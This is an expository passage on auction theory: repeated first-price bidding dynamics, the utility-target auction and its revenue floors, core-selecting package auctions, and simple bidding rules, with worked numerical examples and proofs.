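The timing part of the condition is the easier of the two to overlook. Suppose losers still intend to raise their bids eventually, but winners are quicker to cut theirs. Both bids again start at 7, with Ann winning.

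| Change | Ann's bid | Beth's bid | Winner | Price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7 | 7 | Ann | 7 |
| Ann cuts | 6 | 7 | Beth | 7 |
| Beth cuts | 6 | 6 | Beth (tie) | 6 |
| Beth cuts | 6 | 5 | Ann | 6 |
| Ann cuts | 5 | 5 | Ann (tie) | 5 |
| Ann cuts | 4 | 5 | Beth | 5 |
| Beth cuts | 4 | 4 | Beth (tie) | 4 |

The price falls by 1 for every two cuts and reaches zero after fourteen cuts. The bidder who cuts is always the one who has the item, so no loser ever lowers her bid. Neither bidder refuses to raise, because each time her rival cuts one step too far and the loser gets the item back before she has acted.

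At zero, nobody can cut any further, and the loser eventually raises her bid and the price rises. But nothing stops it from falling again, so the seller is not guaranteed a price above zero, even though both bidders would respond to a loss if they had the time.

The result therefore depends on how fast losers react compared with winners. Losers who review their bids once a week are fast enough if winners review theirs once a month. Hoy and colleagues justify the assumption that losers react faster with anecdotal evidence that advertisers work hard to get a campaign going and leave it alone once it seems to succeed. Bidding software that lowers a winning bid immediately could easily make winners faster than losers.

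The cycles in Overture's search auctions came from something close to this. Ostrovsky and Edelman calculate the cost for a single advertising slot, where the price climbs evenly from the minimum payment ε to the lower advertiser's value and then collapses. The search engine earns

(v2 + ε) / 2

per click on average, compared with v2 in a second-price auction with truthful bids. With a value of 7 and a minimum of 1, the average is 4.

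Such a collapse breaks both parts of the condition. The advertiser who can go no higher drops her bid to the minimum although she is losing, and her rival then lowers the winning bid to just above hers before she has raised it again. Dropping saves her money only if she still pays for a lower slot, so the assumption that losers don't cut their bids is more reasonable when there is a single item.

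### If winners never cut

Suppose losers are still impatient, but a winner never changes her bid. Ann opens with 9 instead of 3. Beth starts at 2, loses five times as she raises her bid to 7, and stops. Ann continues to pay 9 in every round, although she could keep the item for 7.

The seller's floor holds, since 9 is more than 7, and Ann bears the whole loss. The loss arises because she can see only that she is winning, and she would see the same if Beth were bidding 8 or had stopped bidding. To find out which, she has to cut her bid and risk losing a round.

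Ann can also end up overpaying after a modest opening bid. If Beth leaves the market once the price has reached 7, Ann keeps paying 7 with no rival. Or Ann may lose patience as the price climbs and jump from 5 to 10, which leaves her with no profit. The model rules out such jumps, but they would not hurt the seller, because a larger raise can only push the price up.

If Ann sometimes cuts her bid, she goes from 9 to 8 to 7, loses at 6, and then goes back up to 7 and 8. Her bid ends up where it would have if she had opened with 3. Cutting lowers the price towards v2, and impatient losers keep it from falling further.

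### The resemblance to an ascending auction

The climb from 3 to 7 looks much like an ascending (English) auction, except that it is spread over many sales.

Haile and Tamer (2003), in *Inference with an Incomplete Model of English Auctions*, make two assumptions about bidding in ascending auctions, nearly as modest as those of Hoy and colleagues. Bidders do not bid more than they are willing to pay, and they do not let an opponent win at a price they are willing to beat. These assumptions do not determine what anyone bids. A bidder may raise the price by several increments at once, stop bidding while others are raising the price, or never bid at all.

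They still put a floor under the price. If Beth loses at a price p and the smallest permitted raise is Δ, then her value is at most p + Δ, since otherwise she would have bid again. The same holds for every other loser, so

p ≥ v2 − Δ.

If bids are whole numbers and Beth loses an item she values at 7, the price is at least 6. At a price of 5, she could have bid 6 and gained 1. At 6, she would have had to bid 7 and would have gained nothing, so she may stop bidding. Haile and Tamer use the same inequality to work out from prices at US Forest Service timber auctions what losing bidders' values could have been.

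Fixed bid steps can move the price away from v2, the second-highest value, in much the same way in both settings. *Optimal Design of English Auctions with Discrete Bid Levels* (David, Rogers and colleagues) lists the ways an ascending auction can end when bids have to be at set levels. Suppose the levels are whole numbers and the two highest values are 10 and 7.50. If the bidder with value 10 is ahead at 7, nobody bids 8 and she pays 7. If her rival is ahead at 7, she has to bid 8 to win, and the seller gets more than v2. If the values are 7.80 and 7.50 instead, neither will bid 8, and whoever is ahead at 7 gets the item, even if it is the bidder who values it less.

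Ann's price of 7 or 8 depends in the same way on who won the previous round. But she can move back and forth between 7 and 8 in the repeated auction, whereas an ascending auction has one final price.

An ascending auction also needs no assumption about winners' patience, because bidders cannot lower or withdraw their bids, even when their rivals are slow to respond. In the repeated first-price auction, every round is a new sale, so the winner can bid less in the next one. The assumption that losers move first replaces the ascending auction's rule against lowering bids.

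The seller also loses revenue while the price climbs, because in the repeated auction she sells the item at each low price along the way, whereas in an ascending auction she sells it only at the final price. Over the first eight rounds of the example she collects 3, 3, 4, 4, 5, 5, 6 and 6, a total of 36, while a second-price auction with truthful bids would have earned 56. This loss matters little if the auction runs thousands of times, but it grows if losers are slow to raise their bids, because the guarantee limits the number of bid changes and not the number of sales. If each raise takes a week and the item sells every minute, the price in the example needs about eight weeks to reach 7.

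A loser may also have a good reason not to raise her bid when sales repeat. Suppose Beth needs only one car and would gain 2 by buying the one on offer for 5. If she expects an 80% chance of getting a similar car for 4 at the next sale, waiting is worth 2.40 to her on average, so she lets a rival have this one. For this reason, Kim, Kim and Pal (2026), in *Partial Identification of the Valuation Distribution in Sequential English Auctions*, replace Haile and Tamer's second assumption with the assumption that a loser gives up when she expects to gain at least as much from later sales as from winning now. They estimate that the option to wait lowers first-sale revenue by 8–11% in Korean wholesale used-car auctions.

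The example of Ann and Beth leaves this out, because both want the item again in every round. That assumption fits an advertiser who wants to appear beside today's searches and tomorrow's, since winning tomorrow doesn't make up for losing today. It fits used cars much less well, so the losers' impatience is a stronger assumption there than it looks.

When losers are impatient, the floor holds in every round after the climb, a stronger guarantee than a floor on average revenue. Ahunbay, Zheng and Lin (2026), in *Gradient Dynamics in First-Price Auctions*, prove nearly the same floor for bidders who use online gradient ascent, an algorithm that keeps shifting a bidder's choice of bids in whichever direction would have earned her more. With whole-number bids, long-run average revenue from these bidders is at least v2 − 2, or 5 in the example, but the price in any single round may be lower.

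## Auctions in which bidders name the profit they want

When Beth bids 5 for an item she values at 7, she is asking for a profit of 2. With a single item, it makes no difference whether a bidder names a price or a profit. The choice matters when an auction can end in several ways, such as different orders of ads on a search page. An advertiser who wants a profit of $200 an hour would offer different prices for the top and second slots.

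In the utility-target auction of Hoy and colleagues, each bidder reports her value for every possible outcome and the profit she wants. She pays what she bid, as in a first-price auction.

### Too few prices and too many

In Overture's generalized first-price (GFP) auction, each advertiser bid a single price per click for all slots. This bid format was too simple for the auction to have a pure equilibrium, so the bids cycled.

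Bidders could instead name a separate price for every outcome. *Menu Auctions, Resource Allocation, and Economic Influence* (Bernheim and Whinston, 1986) found that such auctions can have bad equilibria. In the paper's example, a seller can sell an object whole or in two parts to two bidders who know each other's values.

| | First part | Second part | Whole object |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value to A | 6 | 5 | 8 |
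| Value to B | 5 | 6 | 7 |

The efficient outcome, which has the highest total value, 12, gives the first part to A and the second to B. But suppose each bids 7 for the whole object and nothing for the parts. A wins the tie and makes a profit of 1. To win the first part alone, A would have to bid more than 7, because B bids nothing for the second. B is in the same position, so neither gains by changing her bid, and the whole object goes to a bidder who values it at 8.

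These bids are unrelated to the bidders' values for the parts. A utility-target bid uses a single number to link the prices for all outcomes.

### How the utility-target auction works

A bid consists of a reported value x(o) for each outcome o and a requested profit π, the utility target. The bidder's effective bid for outcome o is

b(o) = max(x(o) − π, 0).

The auctioneer adds up the effective bids for each outcome and chooses the outcome with the largest total, keeping the previous winning outcome if there is a tie. Each bidder pays her effective bid for the chosen outcome. A bidder who reported her true values makes a profit of exactly π if the outcome is worth at least π to her. If it is worth less, she pays nothing and makes a profit below π.

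In the example, suppose both bidders report their true values, A asks for a profit of 5 and B asks for 4. A's effective bids are 1 for the first part, 0 for the second and 3 for the whole, and B's are 1, 2 and 3. Splitting the object brings in 1 + 2 = 3, the same as selling it whole to either bidder. If the tie is broken in favour of the split, each bidder gets the profit she asked for. If either asked for more, the split would bring in less than her rival's bid of 3 for the whole object, and she would get nothing.

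The seller earns 3 in this efficient outcome and 7 in the inefficient equilibrium, so an efficient outcome can earn the seller less. The revenue guarantees for this auction are lower bounds and do not imply that it earns the most.

### Why a bidder can report her true values

A bidder can misreport her values, but she has no reason to. Hoy and colleagues prove that if the other bids are fixed, she can earn as much by reporting her true values and choosing a suitable π as she can with any other bid. They call this quasi-truthfulness.

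Suppose some bid by a bidder makes outcome o win and gives her a profit of u. Now suppose she instead reports her true values and asks for a profit of u.

1. Her effective bid for o becomes v(o) − u, which is what she was already paying, so the total for o does not change.
2. If o still wins, she earns u as before.
3. If another outcome wins, its total must have gone up. The other bidders have not moved, so her own bid for that outcome must have gone up and is now above zero. With true values and a positive effective bid, her profit is exactly u.

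The proof assumes that the auctioneer breaks ties between outcomes in a fixed order.

For example, a bidder might value outcome 1 at 10 and outcome 2 at 6, while the others bid a total of 3 for outcome 1 and 6 for outcome 2. If she bids 5 for outcome 1 and nothing for outcome 2, outcome 1 wins by 8 to 6 and she earns 5. If she instead reports her values of 10 and 6 and asks for a profit of 5, her effective bids are 5 and 1, so outcome 1 wins by 8 to 7 and she again earns 5.

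Her only real decision is therefore how much profit to ask for. If B(o) is the total the others bid for outcome o, the most she can get is

max over o of [v(o) + B(o)] − max over o of B(o).

Here that is 13 − 6 = 7. She needs to bid only 3 for outcome 1 to bring it level with outcome 2. She would also make a profit of 7 under the VCG mechanism if the others' bids were their true values.

Bernheim and Whinston had proved the same property for auctions in which bidders name a price for every outcome. A bidder in such an auction always has a best response in which her prices differ by as much as her values do, except where a price would be negative. Later work on package auctions, in which bidders bid for combinations of items, calls this profit-target bidding.

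The property does not remove the inefficient equilibrium in the example, because a bidder may still use other bids that do equally well, but it does make that equilibrium fragile. B earns nothing there, and loses nothing by reporting her true values and asking for no profit. That puts a bid of 6 on the second part, so A can ask for a profit of 5 and get the first part for 1.

Reporting true values to the same seller every day can be risky. In a second-price auction, a seller who knows that a bidder values the item at 10 can set a reserve price just below 10 in the next round and collect it. In a utility-target auction the seller can also set a high reserve, but the bidder pays more only if she decides to ask for less profit. Hoy and colleagues compare this stand-off to a game of chicken. Because the winner pays her bid, she never faces a surprise charge, but a seller who is willing to lose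 sales can still hold out for a higher price.

### Equilibria that a group of bidders would upset

Some equilibria survive only because bidders cannot act together. Hoy and colleagues give an example with three bidders and three outcomes.

| Bidder | Values for outcomes 1, 2, 3 | Bids for outcomes 1, 2, 3 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 1.5, 0 | 1, 0, 0 |
| B | 1, 1.5, 0 | 1, 0, 0 |
| C | 0, 0, 2 | 0, 0, 2 |

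Outcome 1 wins the tie, and A and B each pay 1 and make no profit. Both would prefer outcome 2, but a bidder acting alone would have to pay more than 2 to make it win, and it is worth only 1.5 to her. If each bid slightly more than 1 for it, both would gain almost 0.5.

Bids are cooperatively envy-free if no group of bidders would jointly pay what it takes to make another outcome win. If o* is the winning outcome, the condition for every other outcome o is

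Σ max([v_i(o) − b_i(o)] − [v_i(o*) − b_i(o*)], 0) ≤ Σ [b_i(o*) − b_i(o)],

where both sums run over all bidders i. The left side is the most that the bidders who would gain from a switch to o would add to their current bids for it. The right side is the amount by which o is behind. For outcome 2 in the example, A and B would each add up to 1.5, which makes 3, and the outcome is behind by only 2, so the bids fail the condition.

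Bidders in a single auction might have no chance to arrange this. When the auction repeats, A and B can each raise their bids for outcome 2 and see whether it wins, so Hoy and colleagues regard equilibria that fail the condition as unrealistic. Bernheim and Whinston reached a similar conclusion for bidders who can talk to each other. They considered only the equilibria that no group of bidders would leave for an agreement its members would keep. These equilibria are all efficient and give the bidders the same profits as profit-target bidding.

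### Efficiency and two revenue floors

Three results follow from the condition with a little algebra.

**Cooperatively envy-free bids select an efficient outcome.** Replacing each maximum on the left by its first term can only make the left side smaller, so the inequality still holds. All the bids then cancel, which leaves

Σ v_i(o) ≤ Σ v_i(o*).

No other outcome has a higher total value.

**Every bidder pays at least her VCG payment.** Take a bidder k, and let o be the outcome that would be best for the others if she were absent. Drop her own term on the left, which is never negative, and replace the other maxima by their first terms. The other bidders' bids cancel, leaving

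Σ over i ≠ k of [v_i(o) − v_i(o*)] ≤ b_k(o*) − b_k(o) ≤ b_k(o*).

The left side is what the others lose because she takes part, which is her VCG payment.

**Revenue is at least the second-price threat.** Bidders who prefer another outcome o would pay up to v_i(o) − v_i(o*) each to replace the efficient one. The second-price threat is the largest total that any such group would pay:

max over o of Σ max(v_i(o) − v_i(o*), 0).

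To prove this revenue bound, we move the bids for o to the left side of the condition. Each bidder's term becomes the larger of v_i(o) − v_i(o*) + b_i(o*) and b_i(o), which is at least max(v_i(o) − v_i(o*), 0) because no effective bid is negative. The right side is then the total of the winning bids, which is the seller's revenue.

With a single item, the threat and the VCG payment both equal v2. With more outcomes, either can be higher. For example, when A and B split the object, VCG revenue is 3, but the threat is 2, which is the extra amount A would pay to have the whole object.

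None of these derivations assumes that the bids are an equilibrium. In a repeated auction, where bids may keep changing, both lower bounds still hold for as long as the bids stay cooperatively envy-free.

### Where the VCG mechanism earns nothing

The second-price threat matters most when several bidders want the same outcome. In the earlier example with four bidders, outcome 1 is worth 1 to each of three bidders, and outcome 2 is worth 2 to the fourth. The VCG mechanism chooses outcome 1 and earns nothing. The second-price threat is 2, because the fourth bidder would pay 2 for outcome 2. In a utility-target auction with cooperatively envy-free bids, the three supporters of outcome 1 together pay at least 2. If they split a payment of 2 equally, each pays 2/3 and makes a profit of 1/3.

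Shared interests of this kind are common in advertising. *Coopetitive Ad Auctions* (Hoy, Jain and Wilkens, 2012), which first used the envy-free condition for a single ad slot, describes a Google search for "samsung intel laptop" that showed an Intel ad above a Samsung ad for laptops with Intel processors. Intel was paying a premium to beat an ad that would also have sold its products. If companies could bid for each other's ads, Intel could support both ads.

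Package auctions have the same weakness. *Core-Selecting Package Auctions* (Day and Milgrom, 2007) considers the sale of two identical items. One bidder will pay 10 for the pair and nothing for a single item. Two others will each pay 10 for one item and nothing extra for a second. The VCG mechanism gives one item to each of these two and charges them nothing.

The seller could then raise her revenue from 0 to 10 by disqualifying one of the winners. And a single company that wants both items could avoid paying 10 by posing as the two small bidders.

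### Core-selecting auctions

Day and Milgrom's remedy uses the core, a concept from cooperative game theory. An outcome is in the core if no group of bidders could offer the seller a different deal that she and all of them would prefer. A core-selecting auction always chooses such an outcome, judged by the values that bidders report. In the example with two items, the two winners must together pay 10. The first-price package auction is core-selecting. So is the ascending proxy auction in Ausubel and Milgrom's *Ascending Auctions with Package Bidding* (2002), where bidders report their values once and an ascending auction is then run using those reports.

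Day and Milgrom prove that an auction that chooses the efficient outcome for the reported values is core-selecting if and only if a bidder can never earn more than her VCG profit by posing as several bidders. They also show that core-selecting auctions share equilibria when bidders know each other's values. If each bidder asks for the profit she gets in the same core outcome, and no other core outcome is better for all the bidders, the bids are an equilibrium of every core-selecting auction.

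Hoy and colleagues acknowledge that their results on efficiency and the VCG revenue floor in the utility-target auction closely resemble these results. Their auction also covers sales of things other than packages, such as ads that several companies value, and their analysis of repeated bidding is new.

An important drawback of core-selecting auctions is that truthful bidding is no longer a dominant strategy, and according to *Non-decreasing Payment Rules for Combinatorial Auctions* (2022), no core-selecting payment rule can make it one. The rule most common in practice, VCG-nearest, takes the core payments with the lowest total and picks those closest to the VCG payments. In the two-item example, each winner pays 5. If one of them reports a value of 6 instead of 10, the other's VCG payment rises from 0 to 4. The winner who understated her value then pays 3, saving 2, and the other pays 7.

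Governments have accepted this drawback, and spectrum auctions that use the rule have raised over $15 billion, according to Bosshard and Seuken (2020) in *The Cost of Simple Bidding in Combinatorial Auctions*. Other papers look for different compromises. *Core-competitive Auctions* (2015) keeps truthful bidding and looks for auctions whose revenue is comparable to the lowest core revenue. It considers search pages where a space can hold either several text ads or one large image ad, and where VCG revenue can be an arbitrarily small fraction of the lowest core revenue. *Weakest Bidder Types and New Core-Selecting Combinatorial Auctions* (2025) keeps core payments but uses what the seller already knows about the bidders' possible values to set a higher minimum for each payment.

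### Sharing the payment

The revenue floors do not determine how much each bidder pays. If two bidders each value outcome 1 at 100 and a third values outcome 2 at 99, the first two can split a total payment of 99 in any way and still be in equilibrium.

The split can also affect revenue. In an example from *Coopetitive Ad Auctions*, A, B and C each value a click on the first ad at 1. A click on the second ad is worth 1 to A and 1 to a fourth advertiser, and a click on the third is worth 1 to B and 1 to a fifth. B and C must together bid at least 1 for the first ad to beat the second, and A and C must together bid at least 1 for it to beat the third. If C pays 1, A and B pay nothing and the seller earns 1. If C pays nothing, A and B pay 1 each and the seller earns 2.

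Hoy and colleagues single out the egalitarian equilibrium, which spreads profits as evenly as the envy-free condition allows. It makes the lowest profit as high as possible, then the next lowest, and so on. An algorithm finds it as follows:

1. Give every bidder her true values and a requested profit of zero. The efficient outcome wins.
2. Raise all the requests at the same speed until one reaches the bidder's value for the winning outcome, or until going further would break the envy-free condition.
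3. Stop raising the requests of the bidders who have reached a limit.
4. Continue with the rest until nobody's request can rise.

Suppose A values outcome 1 at 5, B values it at 1, and C values outcome 2 at 3. C gets no value from outcome 1, so her request stays at zero and she bids 3 for outcome 2. The requests of A and B rise together to 1, where B's stops because B pays nothing. A's request continues to 2, where her bid of 3 matches C's. A pays 3, and A, B and C make profits of 2, 1 and 0. In the advertising example, A, B and C each ask for 0.50, and the seller earns 1.50.

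The algorithm also shows that a utility-target auction always has a pure equilibrium that is cooperatively envy-free. The algorithm's running time grows moderately with the number of outcomes, so it is practical for a handful of ads. It is harder to use for a package auction, where ten items can be divided among five bidders in nearly ten million ways.

### A price for each slot

In the earlier search advertising example, three advertisers value a click at $10, $4 and $2 and compete for slots with 200 and 100 clicks an hour. In a utility-target auction, each reports her value per click and the hourly profit she wants. Suppose they report their true values and ask for the profits they would earn under the VCG mechanism.

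| Advertiser | Profit requested | Bid for the top slot | Bid for the second slot |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 | $1,400 | $600 ($3 a click) | $0 |
| $4 | $200 | $600 ($3 a click) | $200 ($2 a click) |
| $2 | $0 | $400 ($2 a click) | $200 ($2 a click) |

The efficient order, with the $10 advertiser on top and the $4 advertiser second, totals $800. The best alternatives also total $800, so neither advertiser can ask for a dollar more profit without losing her slot. The search engine earns $800 an hour, the same as under the VCG mechanism.

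The $4 advertiser offers $3 a click for the top slot while paying $2 for the second. Her higher offer keeps the $10 advertiser from bidding less, and she does not have to pay it. Under GFP rules she could name only one price, so to offer $3 for the top slot she would have had to pay $3 for the second.

Hoy and colleagues explain why bids do not settle when an advertiser pays the same price per click in every slot. Stable bids would have to be equal for all the advertisers shown, because otherwise one of them could bid less and keep her place. But if the bids are equal, any of these advertisers can take the top slot by bidding slightly more. No set of bids is therefore stable unless the top slot is worth less than the smallest permitted raise.

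The search engine can charge the $10 advertiser $3 for each click, which is her value minus her requested profit per expected click. Alternatively, it can charge her the full $10 and pay her a fixed rebate of $1,400 an hour. The rebate is easier to understand but riskier for the search engine. If only 100 people click in an hour, it receives $1,000 and pays out $1,400.

### Bidders who are unsure of their rivals

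So far, bidders have responded to bids they know. Dütting, Fischer and Parkes (2013), in *Expressiveness and Robustness of First-Price Position Auctions*, ask whether the same auction for advertising slots can work well both when advertisers know each other's values and when they know only the distribution. To meet their standard, the auction must have an efficient equilibrium in both cases, and every efficient equilibrium must raise at least the truthful VCG revenue. They compare auctions that take a single bid and scale it for each slot with auctions that take a separate bid for each slot.

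| Auction | Single bid | Separate bid for each slot |
|---|---|---|
| VCG | Revenue can be a tiny fraction of truthful VCG revenue | Has an efficient equilibrium with zero revenue |
| GSP | Same problem, and sometimes no equilibrium when values are private | Has an efficient equilibrium with zero revenue |
| GFP | Sometimes no equilibrium when values are known | Meets both requirements |

Separate bids for each slot can harm revenue in the VCG and GSP auctions because each advertiser can choose to bid only for the slot she expects to get, so nobody pushes up anyone else's price. In a first-price auction an advertiser pays her own bid, so she can get a slot cheaply only if her rivals bid little for it.

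When values are known, the equilibrium that Dütting and colleagues construct for the GFP auction uses profit-target bids, as in the table of three advertisers. When values are private, each advertiser's bid for a slot is the VCG payment she would expect to make if she won it. Suppose three advertisers' values per click are drawn uniformly between $0 and $1, and the slots get 200 and 100 clicks. An advertiser with a value of $0.80 then bids $80 for the top slot and $40 for the second. Her profit would be $80 on the top slot and $40 on the second, so these are not profit-target bids.

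No single profit request combined with her true value produces these two bids. If she asked for $80, her bid for the second slot would be zero. She could produce them by reporting a value of $0.40 and asking for no profit, but that would misreport her value. Quasi-truthfulness therefore depends on bidders facing known bids. Dütting and colleagues compare one bid with a bid for every slot, so their result does not show whether a utility-target bid, which has two numbers, would be enough in both cases.

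Bosshard and Seuken show that in package auctions, a bidder who is uncertain about rivals' bids may even gain by bidding on items she doesn't want. Suppose a bidder values item X at 10 and has no use for item Y, and bids are whole numbers. Half the time, rivals bid 3 for X and 5 for Y. The other half, a rival bids 7 for X and nobody bids for Y. If she bids 4 for X alone and 8 for the two items together, she gets X for 4 in the first case, because her 4 and the rival's 5 for Y total 9, more than any other combination of bids. In the second case, she wins both items for 8. She earns 4 on average, whereas the best single bid for X earns 3.

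She values X alone as much as the two items together, so a profit-target bid would offer the same price for both. Bosshard and Seuken describe a class of first-price package auctions in which at least one bidder uses bids of this kind in every Bayes-Nash equilibrium. In the worst case, a bidder who wants a single item has to bid on a number of packages that grows exponentially with the number of items.

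How much this matters in a repeated auction depends on how stable the competition is. An advertiser who faces the same rivals with similar bids every day is close to the case of known bids, and can find the right profit request by trying slightly different ones. If her rivals or their values change between auctions, she has to use the same request in many different situations, and she may lose some profit by reporting her true values.

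## How simple bidding rules secure revenue in complex auctions

The revenue floors of the utility-target auction hold as long as bids are cooperatively envy-free, meaning that no group of bidders would jointly pay what it takes to make another outcome win. Bidders cannot check this without seeing the other bids, but Hoy and colleagues prove that bids still reach this condition if bidders follow two simple rules. A third rule keeps bidders from overpaying, and a fourth determines how they share the payment.

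In the model, every bidder reports her true values, so she can change her bid only by changing the profit π she requests. Bids change one at a time, in steps of a fixed size ε. A bidder raises her bid by asking for ε less profit and lowers it by asking for ε more. As before, a bidder wins if she gets the profit she asks for, and she needs to observe only whether she has won.

### The four rules

- **A1.** A loser raises her bid sooner or later, unless somebody else's change makes her a winner first. Losers never lower their bids, and winners never raise theirs.
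- **A2.** Losers are less patient than winners. As long as there is a loser, the next bid to change is a loser's, and it goes up.
- **A3.** A winner lowers her bid sooner or later, unless somebody else's change makes her a loser first.
- **A4.** Among losers, the one who asks for the most profit raises her bid first.

A1 is easy for a bidder to follow. If the other bids stay fixed, a loser who asks for less profit either keeps the profit she has or gets all the profit she now asks for. She cannot gain by lowering her bid, and a winner cannot gain by raising hers. A3 is riskier, because a winner who asks for one step more profit may lose her whole profit until she lowers her demand again.

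A4 is the hardest to justify. It ranks bidders' delays by the profits they ask for, but bidders don't know how much profit the others ask for. Hoy and colleagues cite anecdotal evidence that large advertisers manage their bids more actively because they have more at stake. But a large advertiser may accept a thin margin and so ask for little profit.

| Rules | Where the bids end up |
|---|---|
| A1 and A2 | Within one step of the envy-free set, so the revenue floors hold |
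| A1 and A3 | Within one step of bids that are not envy-free, so bidders do not overpay |
| A1 to A3 | Near the boundary of the envy-free set |
| A1 to A4 | Near the egalitarian equilibrium, which spreads profits as evenly as possible |

### A run with two outcomes

Suppose A values outcome 1 at 6, B values it at 4, and C values outcome 2 at 6. Outcome 1 is efficient because its total value is 10, compared with 6 for outcome 2. The VCG mechanism would collect 2 from A and nothing from B. The second-price threat is 6, the amount C would pay to have outcome 2 instead.

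Bidders A, B and C open by asking for profits of 5, 3 and 3, and change their requests in steps of 1. A and B then bid 1 each for outcome 1, and C bids 3 for outcome 2 and wins. Ties go to the outcome that won most recently.

| Who raises her bid | Profits requested by A, B, C | Total for outcome 1 | Total for outcome 2 | Winning outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opening bids | 5, 3, 3 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
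| A | 4, 3, 3 | 3 | 3 | 2 (tie) |
| A | 3, 3, 3 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| C | 3, 3, 2 | 4 | 4 | 1 (tie) |
| C | 3, 3, 1 | 4 | 5 | 2 |
| A | 2, 3, 1 | 5 | 5 | 2 (tie) |
| B | 2, 2, 1 | 6 | 5 | 1 |
| C | 2, 2, 0 | 6 | 6 | 1 (tie) |

Everybody is now a winner. C gets nothing, but she asks for nothing. A pays 4, B pays 2, and the seller collects 6.

A and B end up with equal profits because of A4. Whenever both are losing, the one requesting more profit raises her bid, which brings their requests closer. If B instead always raised her bid first, she would raise it three times, to her full value of 4, before A raised hers once. The final profit requests would be 4, 0 and 0, so A would pay 2 and B would pay 4. The seller would still collect 6, because A1 and A2 hold in both runs.

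### Why A1 and A2 are enough for the revenue floors

With true value reports, the envy-free condition has a simpler form. Let o* be the winning outcome and let m_i be the profit that bidder i actually gets, which is the smaller of v_i(o*) and π_i. Bids are envy-free if, for every other outcome o,

Σ max(v_i(o) − m_i, 0) ≤ Σ [v_i(o*) − m_i].

The right side is the seller's revenue, and the left side is what the bidders would offer for o if each asked only for the profit she already has. The proof of the first result then takes five steps.

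1. *If everyone is a winner, the bids are envy-free.* Every bidder gets what she asks for, so m_i equals π_i. The condition then says only that no outcome has a higher total bid than o*, which is true because o* won.

2. *Bids fall only from envy-free states.* Under A1, only winners lower their bids, and under A2 they do so only when there are no losers. By step 1, the bids are envy-free at that moment.

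3. *Raising bids cannot take them out of the envy-free set.* Suppose some bidders ask for less, so that each profit m_i falls by some amount d_i, which may be zero. The right side of the condition rises by exactly the sum of these amounts, and the left side rises by at most that sum, so the inequality survives. Outcome o* also keeps winning, because the actual bids for o never exceed the left side.

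4. *Everyone becomes a winner after a limited number of changes.* While there are losers, the only changes are raises, and each lowers one request by ε. No request can go below zero, so the number of raises is at most about

   (sum of the opening requests) / ε.

   In the example the limit is 11, and the bidders needed seven.

5. *From then on, the bids stay within one step of the envy-free set.* Take any later moment at which somebody is losing, and let i be the last bidder who lowered her bid. Just before she did so, the bids were envy-free, and every change since has been a raise. If she has undone her own cut, the bids are envy-free by step 3. If she has not, they differ from an envy-free set of bids by her one step.

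The seller always collects the highest total bid, and one bidder's step changes the total for any outcome by at most ε. Revenue is therefore never more than ε below the second-price threat or VCG revenue, whichever is higher.

If a group of bidders would all prefer another outcome, some of them must be losers, because otherwise the bids would already be envy-free. Each loser independently asks for a little less profit, which raises her bid for every outcome she values highly enough. The total bid for the preferred outcome therefore rises without the group having to meet or agree on anything.

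### What A3 adds

A1 and A2 do not help bidders who start by bidding too high, as Ann's opening bid of 9 showed. If A and B open by asking for no profit, they may keep paying 10 in total for an outcome they could get for 6.

Under A3, winners try lower bids. To show that this works, Hoy and colleagues first suppose that the bids stay envy-free while winners keep lowering them. Each bidder would eventually pay at most ε for the efficient outcome, so the seller would collect at most nε from n bidders. If any bidder prefers another outcome, she would pay more than that to get it once ε is small enough, and the bids would no longer be envy-free. If nobody prefers another outcome, payments fall to zero, as they should without competition.

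Once bids have left the envy-free set, they can re-enter it only by a narrow margin. Suppose one bidder's raise brings them back in. A winner who then cuts her bid lowers the efficient outcome's total by the full step and a rival outcome's total by at most one step. A loser who raises her bid adds nothing to the efficient outcome's total, because she is asking for more than that outcome is worth to her, but she may add to the rival's. Every later change therefore shrinks the efficient outcome's lead or leaves it unchanged, so the bids never get further inside the set than that one raise took them.

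Without A2, however, bids may end up far outside the envy-free set. The seller then has no guaranteed minimum revenue, and prices can collapse, as they did when Ann and Beth both cut their bids before the loser could respond. When A1 to A3 all hold, bids stay near the boundary of the set. Hoy and colleagues add that bids keep moving toward this boundary even as bids and ads change.

The hovering can lower the value of the winning outcome even while the revenue floor holds. In the example, suppose that A tests her final bid by asking for 3 instead of 2. The bids for outcome 1 now total 5, so outcome 2 wins at 6. If A goes back to asking for 2, the outcomes tie and outcome 2 keeps winning. Outcome 1 wins again only when A or B asks for 1, which raises its total to 7. A further bid cut then brings the total back to 6. The seller earns 6, 6, 7 and 6, but in the first two of these four states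 the winning outcome is worth 6 instead of 10. The efficiency result applies to bids inside the envy-free set, but not to bids one step outside it.

How much value this wastes depends on timing, because the rules fix the order of bid changes but not the time between them. If losers respond within a minute and winners test a lower bid once a day, the inefficient outcome lasts only a few minutes a day.

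### How A4 picks out one equilibrium

The proof of the last result groups bidders into levels by their profit in the egalitarian equilibrium, then works up from the lowest level. In the example, C is on the lowest level with a profit of 0, and A and B are on the next level with a profit of 2 each.

Hoy and colleagues first show that every bidder who pays something in this equilibrium has what they call a witness outcome. This outcome ties with the efficient one and would beat it if she asked for more, and no bidder who would lose from the switch has a higher profit than she does. For A and B, the witness is outcome 2. If a bidder had no witness, she could ask for slightly more while somebody with a higher profit made up the difference, which would make the split more even.

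Now suppose that the requests on all the lower levels have settled, and consider a bidder on the next level.

- She cannot be pushed far below her egalitarian profit. To ask for still less, she would have to be losing, and by A4 no other loser could be asking for more. Any bidder on her level or above who asks for more than her own egalitarian profit must therefore be getting it. The lower levels can shift the totals only slightly. Adding up the bids then gives the efficient outcome a higher total than the outcome that is supposed to have won, which is a contradiction. By A3 she will eventually try asking for more, so her request climbs back.
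- She cannot stay far above it either. Bids fall only when everybody is winning, and if she were asking for too much at such a moment, her witness outcome would have a higher total than the efficient one. She would then be a loser and would have to come down.

The result is imprecise when there are many bidders. The proof allows a bidder's request to end up as many as 4^k steps below her egalitarian profit, where k is the number of bidders on lower levels. With ten such bidders, that is over a million steps, so the theorem gives a useful bound for her only if ε is extremely small. Bids may settle in a much narrower range than this. In the two-outcome example, A and B each get between 1 and 3 whenever outcome 1 wins, compared with an egalitarian profit of 2.

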